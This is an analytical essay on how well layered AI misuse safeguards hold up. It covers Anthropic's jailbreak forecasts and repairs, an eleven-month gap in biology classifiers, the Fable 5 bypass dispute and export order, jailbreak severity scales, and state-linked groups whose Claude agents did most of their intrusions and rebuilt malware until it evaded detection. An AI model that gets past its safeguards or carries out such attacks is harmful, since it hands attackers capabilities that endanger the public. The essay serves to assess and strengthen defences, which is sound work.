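In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it had learned of none. This was much better than the forecast, which would have given only modest protection. Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and can use three a day, so he needs ten days of access. That would take about 50 days if a jailbreak were available one day in five, or about 100 days if it were available one day in ten. If he could collect all 30 answers at once, he would only have to wait for the next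 day a jailbreak was available.

"Publicly known" means that anyone could find the jailbreak with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic also pays specialist firms to look for jailbreaks in private forums and black markets. The firms reported none, but Anthropic admits that they may have failed to gain access to the right forums and markets. Bounty hunters and other outside testers did find universal jailbreaks. Each of those weaknesses existed for some time before a tester reported it, so an attacker could have found it first.

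Repairs took longer than the company had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one when it published. Its 2025 tests had suggested that repairs could be quick. Training a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%.

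In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, daily repairs limit a universal jailbreak to about three useful answers. A repair that took ten days would leave time for about 30, which may be enough for a whole project. Anthropic's plan allowed up to ten days for simple repairs, and weeks or months for attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness.

In 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring, in which slower and more capable classifiers examine conversations afterwards, as an important backstop. By February it had made this layer a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. If nobody reviews conversations later, an attacker whose private jailbreak gets past the real-time filters runs little risk of losing his account, and his chance of eventual success rises.

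The company later moved back towards monitoring. When it released Fable 5 in June, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the official reason is that requests in a cyberattack or weapons project may look harmless one at a time and reveal their purpose only as a series. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers have no data retained until it could offer a system that keeps the records in customer-controlled storage. Businesses have good reasons to want privacy, but until then Anthropic has less data to search if it suspects a jailbreak.

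In February Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", a judgement it changed six months later. Anthropic had also built the safeguards and chosen the tests, and it stood to lose money from a worse result.

### Fifty thousand people who needed no jailbreak

Anthropic hires outside workers to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms these workers used. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's second Risk Report.

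A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so two layers failed together. Without the logging, nobody would have learned of a dangerous request unless they went back to the original conversations. Testing the classifier would not have revealed the problem, because the classifier worked wherever it was running.

The remaining layer was hiring, which Anthropic left to the workers' employers. It now says that many of those employers could not have screened out even a less sophisticated attacker, and that such a person could probably have got a job there.

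Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the workers had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests. They found a few conversations that might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

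This is good evidence that the gap did little harm, but weak evidence about deterrence. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, as assumed earlier for illustration, a random group of 50,000 would most likely include no such person. The danger was that such a person might deliberately apply for the job, but they would have done so only if they knew about the gap. Their not knowing about it may have protected the public better than any safeguard did.

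During all eleven months, Anthropic could truthfully report that it knew of no public universal jailbreak. It had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company now rates the risk its models posed that month as low instead of very low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps exist.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of the Risk Reports but had not done so. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should, and finds it odd that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. He also gives the company credit for revealing its mistakes, because he would have expected mistakes at least this bad but did not expect it to disclose them. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the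 lack of reported gaps at other developers does not show that they have fewer.

### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less guarded Mythos 5 to its partners. Before release, government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, so it evidently did not count AISI's jailbreak as universal.

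On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, officials had heard that the researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and that several other companies had also got past the safeguards. The Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately repair the weakness and disable access. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

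There is a reasonable argument for acting first in such a case, because officials who hear of a weakness in the safeguards of an exceptionally capable hacking tool can't tell at once how serious it is. They can reverse a suspension later, but a stolen database or a disabled power grid may not be recoverable. This argument supports a short pause for testing more than an open-ended ban, however, and Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern.

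Anthropic replied that the researchers had found a narrow bypass that gave attackers nothing new. The researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own comparison, several weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

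Anthropic also defended its approach, arguing that no leading developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough for a recall. It had said at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed. It had designed the layers to keep them narrow or make them very expensive, and it intended monitoring to catch the people who used them.

This reply is logically sound, because one hole refutes a claim that there are no holes, and Anthropic had not made that claim. But a system can also be much weaker than its developer believes, and the first hole that outsiders report may be an early sign of this. To tell whether it was, someone would have to measure how broad the bypass was and whether the other layers would have stopped a person who used it to do harm. The public argument was mostly about how broad the bypass was.

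Independent experts disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and said she was not being paid. She judged that it showed "the model working as intended" for defence (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026). Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, calling Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" and pointing out that its restriction had lasted only days.

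Figures from the testing group 0DIN help reconcile these views. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the group worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 was therefore far from impenetrable, but much harder to jailbreak than the models before it. Eleven is a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. The count also doesn't measure how much each jailbreak unlocks, and a single universal jailbreak would matter more than 11 narrow ones.

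Another researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded that some of the examples did not come from the model, that the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that a review of recent use found no dangerous breach. These are again the company's own findings.

Anthropic settled the dispute by training a new classifier, which it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks.

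The new classifier also blocked more ordinary programming requests. Anthropic has since relaxed its safeguards. In August it changed the biology classifiers so that they diverted about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it now lets users look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

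A classifier may raise fewer false alarms because it has become more accurate or because the developer has narrowed the safety margin. A narrower margin makes a slight jailbreak more likely to reach something dangerous. Outsiders could know which had happened only if Anthropic published pass rates before and after each change.

Nobody in this dispute is known to have meant harm, so the dispute provides no direct evidence about deterrence. It may have affected what attackers believe, but it is hard to guess in which direction. They could have read that the safeguards were broken within days, or that a minor breach was enough to bring in the US government.

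### Grading jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Graders score a jailbreak on four dimensions and add up the scores to get a provisional level. The first is how much capability it adds over existing tools, and a jailbreak that scores zero on this gets CJS-0 regardless of the others. The other three are how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get it. Graders may then raise the level, for example if no quick repair is possible or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it.

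CNAS had proposed a similar scheme for the government a few days before Fable 5 returned. The table matches the two.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it unlocks, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate dimension |
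| Does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long automated task? | No separate dimension | Depth |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A jailbreak that works for one answer may be useless to someone who wants the model to run an attack over several hours, as the espionage groups described below did. CNAS's "depth" accounts for this, while Anthropic's draft addresses it only indirectly.

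If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, the bypass would rate CJS-0. But Anthropic made that comparison itself, after the order had taken effect. A scale can't settle a dispute when the parties disagree about the facts used to apply it. CNAS therefore recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and match the government's response to the results.

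The scale is also better suited to common threats than to rare catastrophic ones. A jailbreak known to only one hostile group scores low on discoverability, which lowers its provisional level. This makes sense for estimating how many people will use it. But if one use could kill very many people, secrecy may make the jailbreak more dangerous, because the developer is less likely to find and fix it. Graders can raise the level to correct for this, but only if they know the jailbreak exists.

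### Attackers who tried anyway

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September, and banned accounts and warned victims during a ten-day investigation.

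The classifiers Anthropic had introduced that May covered only biological weapons at first, so the espionage campaign mainly tested refusal training, monitoring and account bans. Refusal training failed to stop the campaign, and monitoring and bans ended it only after some of the damage had occurred.

Deterrence had also failed, since the group chose a product whose owner could watch its activity. In terms of the decision rule, getting caught probably meant a little embarrassment and the loss of some accounts, while success brought the attackers secrets. They apparently also thought Claude more useful than their alternatives. A state can do without a public model, but this case shows that it may use one if it has little enough to lose.

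Public exposure did not discourage imitators either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that every class of attacker it investigated now works in much the same way. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole over 300,000 national identity records from an agency in North Africa. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection.

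Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in that report. As with the 2025 campaign, many victims had already lost their data, so the bans limited these attacks but did not prevent them. Stopping a campaign halfway may be acceptable for data theft, because it protects the remaining targets, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon that needs to work only once.

Some people also tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. WDBO (2026) reports that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. Anthropic had publicised its biological classifiers more than any other safeguard, so these attempts show that the classifiers' reputation does not deter everybody. The attempts don't show how many others it did deter, or whether the people who asked had a serious plan.

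Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos. Attackers used its less capable models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Deterrence by the stronger safeguards is only one possible explanation. The classifiers may have blocked attackers who tried to misuse Fable or Mythos. Attackers may also have expected to be blocked and stayed with Opus, which would be tactical deterrence combined with displacement. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

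The number of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Many serious attempts on Fable would suggest that the classifiers were stopping people who had not been deterred. If attackers rarely tried Fable but kept using Opus, they were probably avoiding it, although its higher price or unfamiliarity could also explain the difference. Anthropic could publish this comparison without revealing how its safeguards work.

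### Keeping the most dangerous abilities back

A developer that doubts its filters can withhold the dangerous ability from the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features, and Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5.

How much protection restricting access provides depends on what the public version can do. No jailbreak can unlock an ability the model lacks. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a universal jailbreak of Fable could expose much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners. When both versions share a model, restricting access adds no barrier to misuse of the public one. It only lets the developer serve the few who need the full model without loosening the filters for everyone.

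Withholding also hurts defenders, who need to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Developers therefore make exceptions, and these grow over time. By February 2026 Anthropic had agreed to let one large life sciences company have up to 10,000 users without biological classifiers, and it had exempted a few hundred other people. It was also willing to serve anyone with the right US security clearance, a type held by millions of people, on isolated government networks.

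A large group of trusted users is hard to protect, even if every one of them is honest. If each of 10,000 users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Since November 2025, Anthropic has approved individual employees of large organisations instead of whole companies, and it pays firms to look for stolen credentials.

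Restricted access has already failed at least once. The Next Web reports that in the spring of 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers that could block an answer. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip, and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

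These failures differ from jailbreaks because a stolen key works no matter how good the classifier is, and a clever prompt does not give access to a partner's account. Restricted access therefore adds some of the diversity that a stack of similar filters lacks. It may also deter people in a way that filters can't, because stealing credentials is a crime and asking a public chatbot a forbidden question usually isn't. The theft also happens at an early stage, when Trager and Zagorcheva expect threats of punishment to work best. The threat does not deter everyone, however. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

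## When a single success could be catastrophic

Filters, account bans and restricted access can lower an attacker's chance of success, but none lowers it to zero. Premise 5 of the argument for imperfect safeguards is that society can tolerate the remaining risk.

Take a hypothetical case. Five people or groups a year make a serious attempt to start a deadly epidemic, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That makes 100 attempts in 20 years, so the chance of at least one success is

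$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. If safeguards cut the chance per attempt tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the 20-year figure falls to about 1%.

Suppose also that a success would kill ten million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19, for which Anthropic cites estimates of 7 to 13 million deaths in its February 2026 Risk Report. The expected number of deaths is then $5 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000$ a year without the safeguards and 5,000 with them. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, using a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, the safeguards are worth nearly $400 billion a year.

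It is less clear whether the remaining 5,000 expected deaths a year are tolerable. Societies accept more than a million road deaths a year in exchange for mobility, but those deaths happen every year and are spread across many separate crashes. In the hypothetical case, at least ten million people die in one out of 100 twenty-year periods, and nobody dies in the other 99.

### Four reasons to treat catastrophe differently

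The calculation treats a yearly 1 in 2,000 chance of ten million deaths as exactly as bad as 5,000 certain deaths a year. There are four reasons to think this is a mistake: the loss is irreversible, nobody can learn from it in time, its probability is unknown, and most of the danger may come from people whom safeguards don't deter.

An insurance company can treat a 1 in 2,000 chance of fire as a small yearly cost because it insures thousands of buildings, and the premiums pay for the one that burns. Humanity has only one world, so it can't spread the risk of catastrophe this way. A defender of the calculation can allow for this by giving catastrophic deaths extra weight. Someone who thinks each death in a catastrophe is three times as bad as a separate death, because hospitals and governments may collapse too, can count the 5,000 as 15,000. This makes the remaining risk look worse, but it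 also makes the safeguards look three times as valuable.

Caution can also cause irreversible losses, since people may die of diseases that researchers would have cured sooner with a less restricted model. Anthropic raised this problem in February when it considered extending its classifiers to cover weapons unlike any that exist. The extension could slow useful biological research, and the company did not know whether any measure that made the risk very low would do society more good than harm.

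Giving a harm more weight works less well as the harm approaches the end of civilisation, because no later benefit could compensate anyone. The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason for developers to prefer decisions they can reverse. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours when the US government objected to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that there may be little anyone can do once a dangerous ability is discovered in a tool already in circulation. The argument is therefore stronger against releasing a dangerous open-weight model than against releasing a guarded one.

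Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the fault. Layered safeguards also rely on being repaired after failures, but nobody can plan to learn from a failure that kills ten million people. Anthropic says that rare catastrophes give few early warnings and are hard to respond to step by step, so it favours prevention.

Developers can still learn from smaller failures. A jailbreak found through a bug bounty reveals a hole in a filter without harming anyone, and when one layer fails but the next one holds, the developer can repair the first. Authorities may also get more warning with some weapons than with others. Anthropic expects that chemical attacks would reach a catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice. A contagious disease, however, might spread widely after the first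 successful attack.

Developers learn from small failures, but mainly about the barriers they can test. Bounty hunters can measure how often a filter fails, but nobody can run a bounty for the rest of the attack. Developers also can't learn from a failure until someone notices it, which took Anthropic eleven months with its contractors' platforms.

The 1 in 1,000 chance in the hypothetical case is invented, and any real estimate could be far off. Suppose that figure is equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high, so that the true chance is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average of those two is about 1 in 200, which raises expected deaths without safeguards from 50,000 to about 250,000 a year. Uncertainty in both directions increases the expected harm here because the high possibility adds much more than the low one takes away.

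Developers can compare options without knowing the true figure. A tenfold reduction prevents 90% of the expected deaths whether the starting chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. This justifies putting safeguards on a model that the developer will release anyway, but not the release itself, because whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on its actual size.

The last reason concerns the people who keep trying, including those whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers. Ninety are amateurs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and ten are capable and committed, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Safeguards that deterred every amateur would reduce the number of attackers by 90% but the expected number of successes by only about 8%.

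A developer can reply that safeguards may stop people they don't deter, and that its model adds little to the danger from people who were already capable. Righetti's estimates for individuals acting alone support the second point. Multiplying his central figures together puts trained laboratory biologists at roughly three quarters of the risk today, but at little more than a tenth of the increase he expects from highly capable AI. People with less training gain much more from its help, so safeguards that stopped only them would prevent most of the added harm. The biologists would then account for most of the remaining risk, so someone who cares about the total would still have reason to worry.

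### Twenty hurdles

Experts on nuclear terrorism have disagreed for two decades about how to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened.

In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), the policy analyst Michael Levi argues that people overestimate terrorists by imagining a perfect plot, which makes any imperfect defence seem worthless. A group has to acquire nuclear material, build a weapon, move it and set it off, and it can fail at any of these steps. Several imperfect defences can work well together because each gives the plot another chance to fail, and a group that changes its plan to avoid one defence may expose itself to another.

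The political scientist John Mueller put numbers on a similar idea in *Atomic Obsession* (2009). He lists 20 hurdles that a group would have to clear. If it had an even chance at each, its chance of clearing all of them would be

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001,$$

or about one in a million. With a one in three chance at each hurdle, it would be less than one in three billion.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, reached a very different answer in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). His model calculates the risk from how many groups might try, how often, by which routes they might get a bomb or the material for one, and how likely they would be to succeed at each stage. His illustrative inputs give a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. If each attempt had Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, groups would have to make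 more than 30,000 attempts a year to produce the same risk. Righetti cites Bunn and Mueller as an example of how experts with similar models can reach vastly different conclusions.

Mueller's result depends partly on how many hurdles he divides the plot into. If he had combined his hurdles in pairs and still allowed an even chance at each, there would be ten hurdles and the chance of success would be about one in 1,000. A group that fails at a hurdle may also be able to try again.

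The more serious objection is that the hurdles are not independent. Suppose that 999 groups in 1,000 have a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle, but one in 1,000 is competent enough to have a 90% chance. A group that competent would clear all 20 about 12% of the time. The average chance across all groups is about one in 8,000, more than 100 times Mueller's figure. Yet anyone who studied only the first hurdle would see almost exactly half of all groups clear it, just as Mueller assumes. Help from a government or from an insider at a nuclear plant could have a similar effect, because it would remove several hurdles at once.

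No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon since Bunn published his model, but that doesn't settle whether his estimate or Mueller's is more accurate. If Bunn's illustrative rate had held for 20 years, there would still have been a 50% chance of no attack. Someone who at first thought the two estimates equally plausible should now favour Mueller's by only two to one.

Levi's argument is encouraging for developers of AI safeguards, because an imperfect safeguard can still be useful if attackers face many other difficulties. But AI can make those difficulties less independent. A jailbroken model that helps with one stage of a plot may help with several others, so getting past the safeguards once could improve an attacker's odds at each of those stages.

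Anthropic also combines the odds of successive steps, though it gives no numbers. For an unprecedented chemical or biological weapon to cause a catastrophe, someone with substantial resources would have to try to design it, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. The company finds each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. That conclusion is reasonable if the steps are mostly unrelated. But a government that has broken international law and spent years on such a weapon has already shown unusual determination, so it is probably more likely than average to complete the later steps.

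### From test results to deaths

Developers test what their models can do, but the public wants to know how many people might die as a result. Righetti tried to use such test results to estimate the possible deaths from one danger, an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes deliberately.

His model multiplies six quantities: how many people have the resources, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share could carry out the rest of the plan without anyone stopping them, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. He then imagines AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and helps them plan the operation. The table gives his estimates before any safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

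| | Today | With highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The central estimate of expected deaths rises sevenfold, but the ranges overlap so much that today's risk could be higher than the risk with highly capable AI. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates. Their medians were similar, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, though some individuals' ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read the reasoning behind the original estimates before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards those estimates.

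The reviewers' uncertainty grew at every stage. The top of their range for the number of capable people is about ten times the bottom. The top is 100 times the bottom for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 times for deaths. A laboratory test can narrow the first range, but it reveals little about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

Increasing both people's chance of success and their willingness to try can also matter much more than increasing either alone. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If instead the share who would try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Both changes together push them above 100,000. If easy access to AI makes people more willing to try as well as more able to succeed, a test of ability alone will greatly understate the danger.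 Safeguards could likewise have a larger combined effect if they reduce both people's chance of success and their willingness to try.

The size of the worst epidemics matters just as much. Most of the estimates that Righetti collected put average deaths between 1 million and 4.5 million, but much of that comes from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Without those epidemics, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Two people could agree about everything a developer can measure and still disagree fourfold about expected deaths, because they disagree about epidemics worse than any they have good data on.

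Even the most measurable of the six quantities is uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

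Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, so the difference means very little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

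The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out Righetti's scenario. With so few successes, the trial is compatible with AI raising the completion rate to as much as 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%. That increase of about 11 points would be slightly more than the ten-point gain he considers dangerous, although he has a harder laboratory task in mind. Models have also improved since then, and people have had more practice using them.

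AI looked more useful in a different kind of trial, described in Anthropic's February report. Participants spent two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. But every plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail. Planning and laboratory work evidently require different skills, and many participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues found online videos more helpful than any AI model.

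The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says experts find such gains hard to measure because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't easily write it down. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that designing part of an organism on a computer, building a living organism, and making a dangerous one are separate achievements. A model that does well at the first may be of little use for the last.

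These uncertainties affect the value of safeguards as well as the size of the threat. If the models of 2025 gave novices almost no practical help even without safeguards, their safeguards prevented almost no harm, however many requests they blocked. If later models can do what Righetti imagines, safeguards that brought the risk back to today's level would prevent about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

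### How much risk is acceptable?

Whether the remaining risk is tolerable also depends on the standard a defender adopts, and at least four are in use.

The strictest standard allows no breach at all. A 2007 US law came close to this by requiring scans of every container bound for the country, but officials kept postponing the deadline because they considered the rule impractical. Anthropic accused the US government of applying a similar standard by objecting to Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak. This standard is attractive because nobody has to estimate a probability. But no known safeguard meets it, so in practice it amounts to a ban on releasing any dangerous model, whatever the benefits.

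Nuclear regulators set numerical limits instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Clymer and colleagues also give their imaginary developer a fixed threshold, but for the expected harm that the model adds. Outsiders can check a claim against a number if someone can estimate the risk well enough. Engineers can do this for a reactor because they know its parts and have decades of operating records. Biosecurity risk estimates are far less reliable, as the wide ranges in Righetti's estimates show.

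A risk limit that looks strict for one company may be lax for the whole industry, so regulators also have to specify whose risk it covers. About 400 reactors operate worldwide, so if each had exactly the benchmark risk, core damage would occur somewhere about once every 25 years. If each of the twelve AI companies with published safety policies used up an allowance of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk would be about 1 in 830 a year.

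A third standard compares the risk with what it would be without the developer's models. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. If a model could help well-resourced teams create new kinds of weapon, the argument has to cover those teams too. Version 3.4, the July update, keeps this wording but extends the argument to well-resourced teams only once a model can replace the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

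This standard is weak because small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten models made a catastrophe 7% more likely than the one before, no single increase might seem significant, but together they would nearly double the risk. Each company can also point to the danger that competitors' models already pose, so they can all pass the test while the total risk keeps rising.

Anthropic anticipates this problem in its policy and promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report that contains it. These rules make the company's reasoning visible but don't limit the total risk.

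The company also does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others do not. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. Version 3.0 drops this commitment, on the grounds that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable future models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors already have strong protections and it does not. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

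The last standard is whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to explain whether they do. The February 2026 report concluded that the company's work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI.

Weighing benefits against risks is sensible in principle, since a safeguard that blocks medical research also harms people. But a company that profits from releasing a model is a poor judge of whether the release is worth the danger. Many of the people who would die in an epidemic would never have used the model. Without an upper limit on risk, a large enough benefit could also justify any risk.

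The four standards lead to different conclusions about the hypothetical case, in which a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe remains each year with the model's safeguards in place.

| Standard | Example | Verdict on the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| No breach | US law on scanning containers | Fails |
| Numerical limit | Nuclear regulators | Fails if the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year |
| No significant increase | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Passes if the risk would be almost as high without the model |
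| Benefits outweigh the risk | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Passes if the benefits exceed about $44 billion a year |

The last figure is the value of 5,000 lives at $8.75 million each, and it assumes that the whole risk comes from the model. If part of the risk would exist without the model, the model's benefits would not need to be as large.

Comparison with existing risk is suited to deciding what one company is responsible for, but it can't establish that the public is safe, because the existing risk may already be too high. Establishing that would require someone to limit the total risk and divide it among developers, which no single company can do. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if outside bodies decided which developers have to make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

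### Barriers outside the model

An attacker who gets past every safeguard on an AI model still has to act in the physical world, where other people can stop him or limit the harm.

One such barrier applies when laboratories order custom-made DNA. Some specialist suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This makes the defences more diverse, since a prompt that fools a chatbot's filter does not help someone pass a supplier's checks. But many suppliers do not belong to the industry's screening consortium, and few have a strong legal duty to screen.

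DNA screening is also less independent of AI safeguards than it seems. One of the abilities Righetti warns about is helping an attacker get around screening and avoid the police. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability would weaken those barriers as well as the model's own safeguards. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict help with evading screening as strictly as help with the weapon itself.

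Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a wider programme in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). Delay means slowing the spread of the knowledge and materials that people could use to start a pandemic, partly by screening DNA orders. Detect means routinely looking for unfamiliar genetic material that is becoming more common, so that health authorities notice a new disease early. Defend means giving essential workers good protective equipment and cleaning the air in buildings, so that hospitals and supplies of food and power keep running while a disease spreads. He puts less trust in vaccines because they may arrive too late.

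Detection and defence measures reduce the number of people an epidemic kills, but do little to lower an attacker's chance of starting one. If they cut deaths per successful attack in the hypothetical case from ten million to one million, expected deaths would fall from 5,000 to 500 a year, while the chance of a successful attack in 20 years would remain 1%. A disaster of that size would still be terrible, but society would be much more likely to recover and learn from it, which weakens two of the reasons for treating catastrophe differently.

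These measures also work against all attackers, including those who use open-weight models or no AI at all. In Righetti's scenario with highly capable AI, unguarded models lead to 14,000 expected deaths a year. Perfect safeguards on every model would reduce this to about 2,000, the level without help from such AI. Measures that cut deaths from any epidemic by 90% would reduce expected deaths to 1,400 a year without AI safeguards, and to about 200 with perfect ones. The 90% is only an assumption, but the comparison shows why a government would be unwise to rely on AI safeguards alone.

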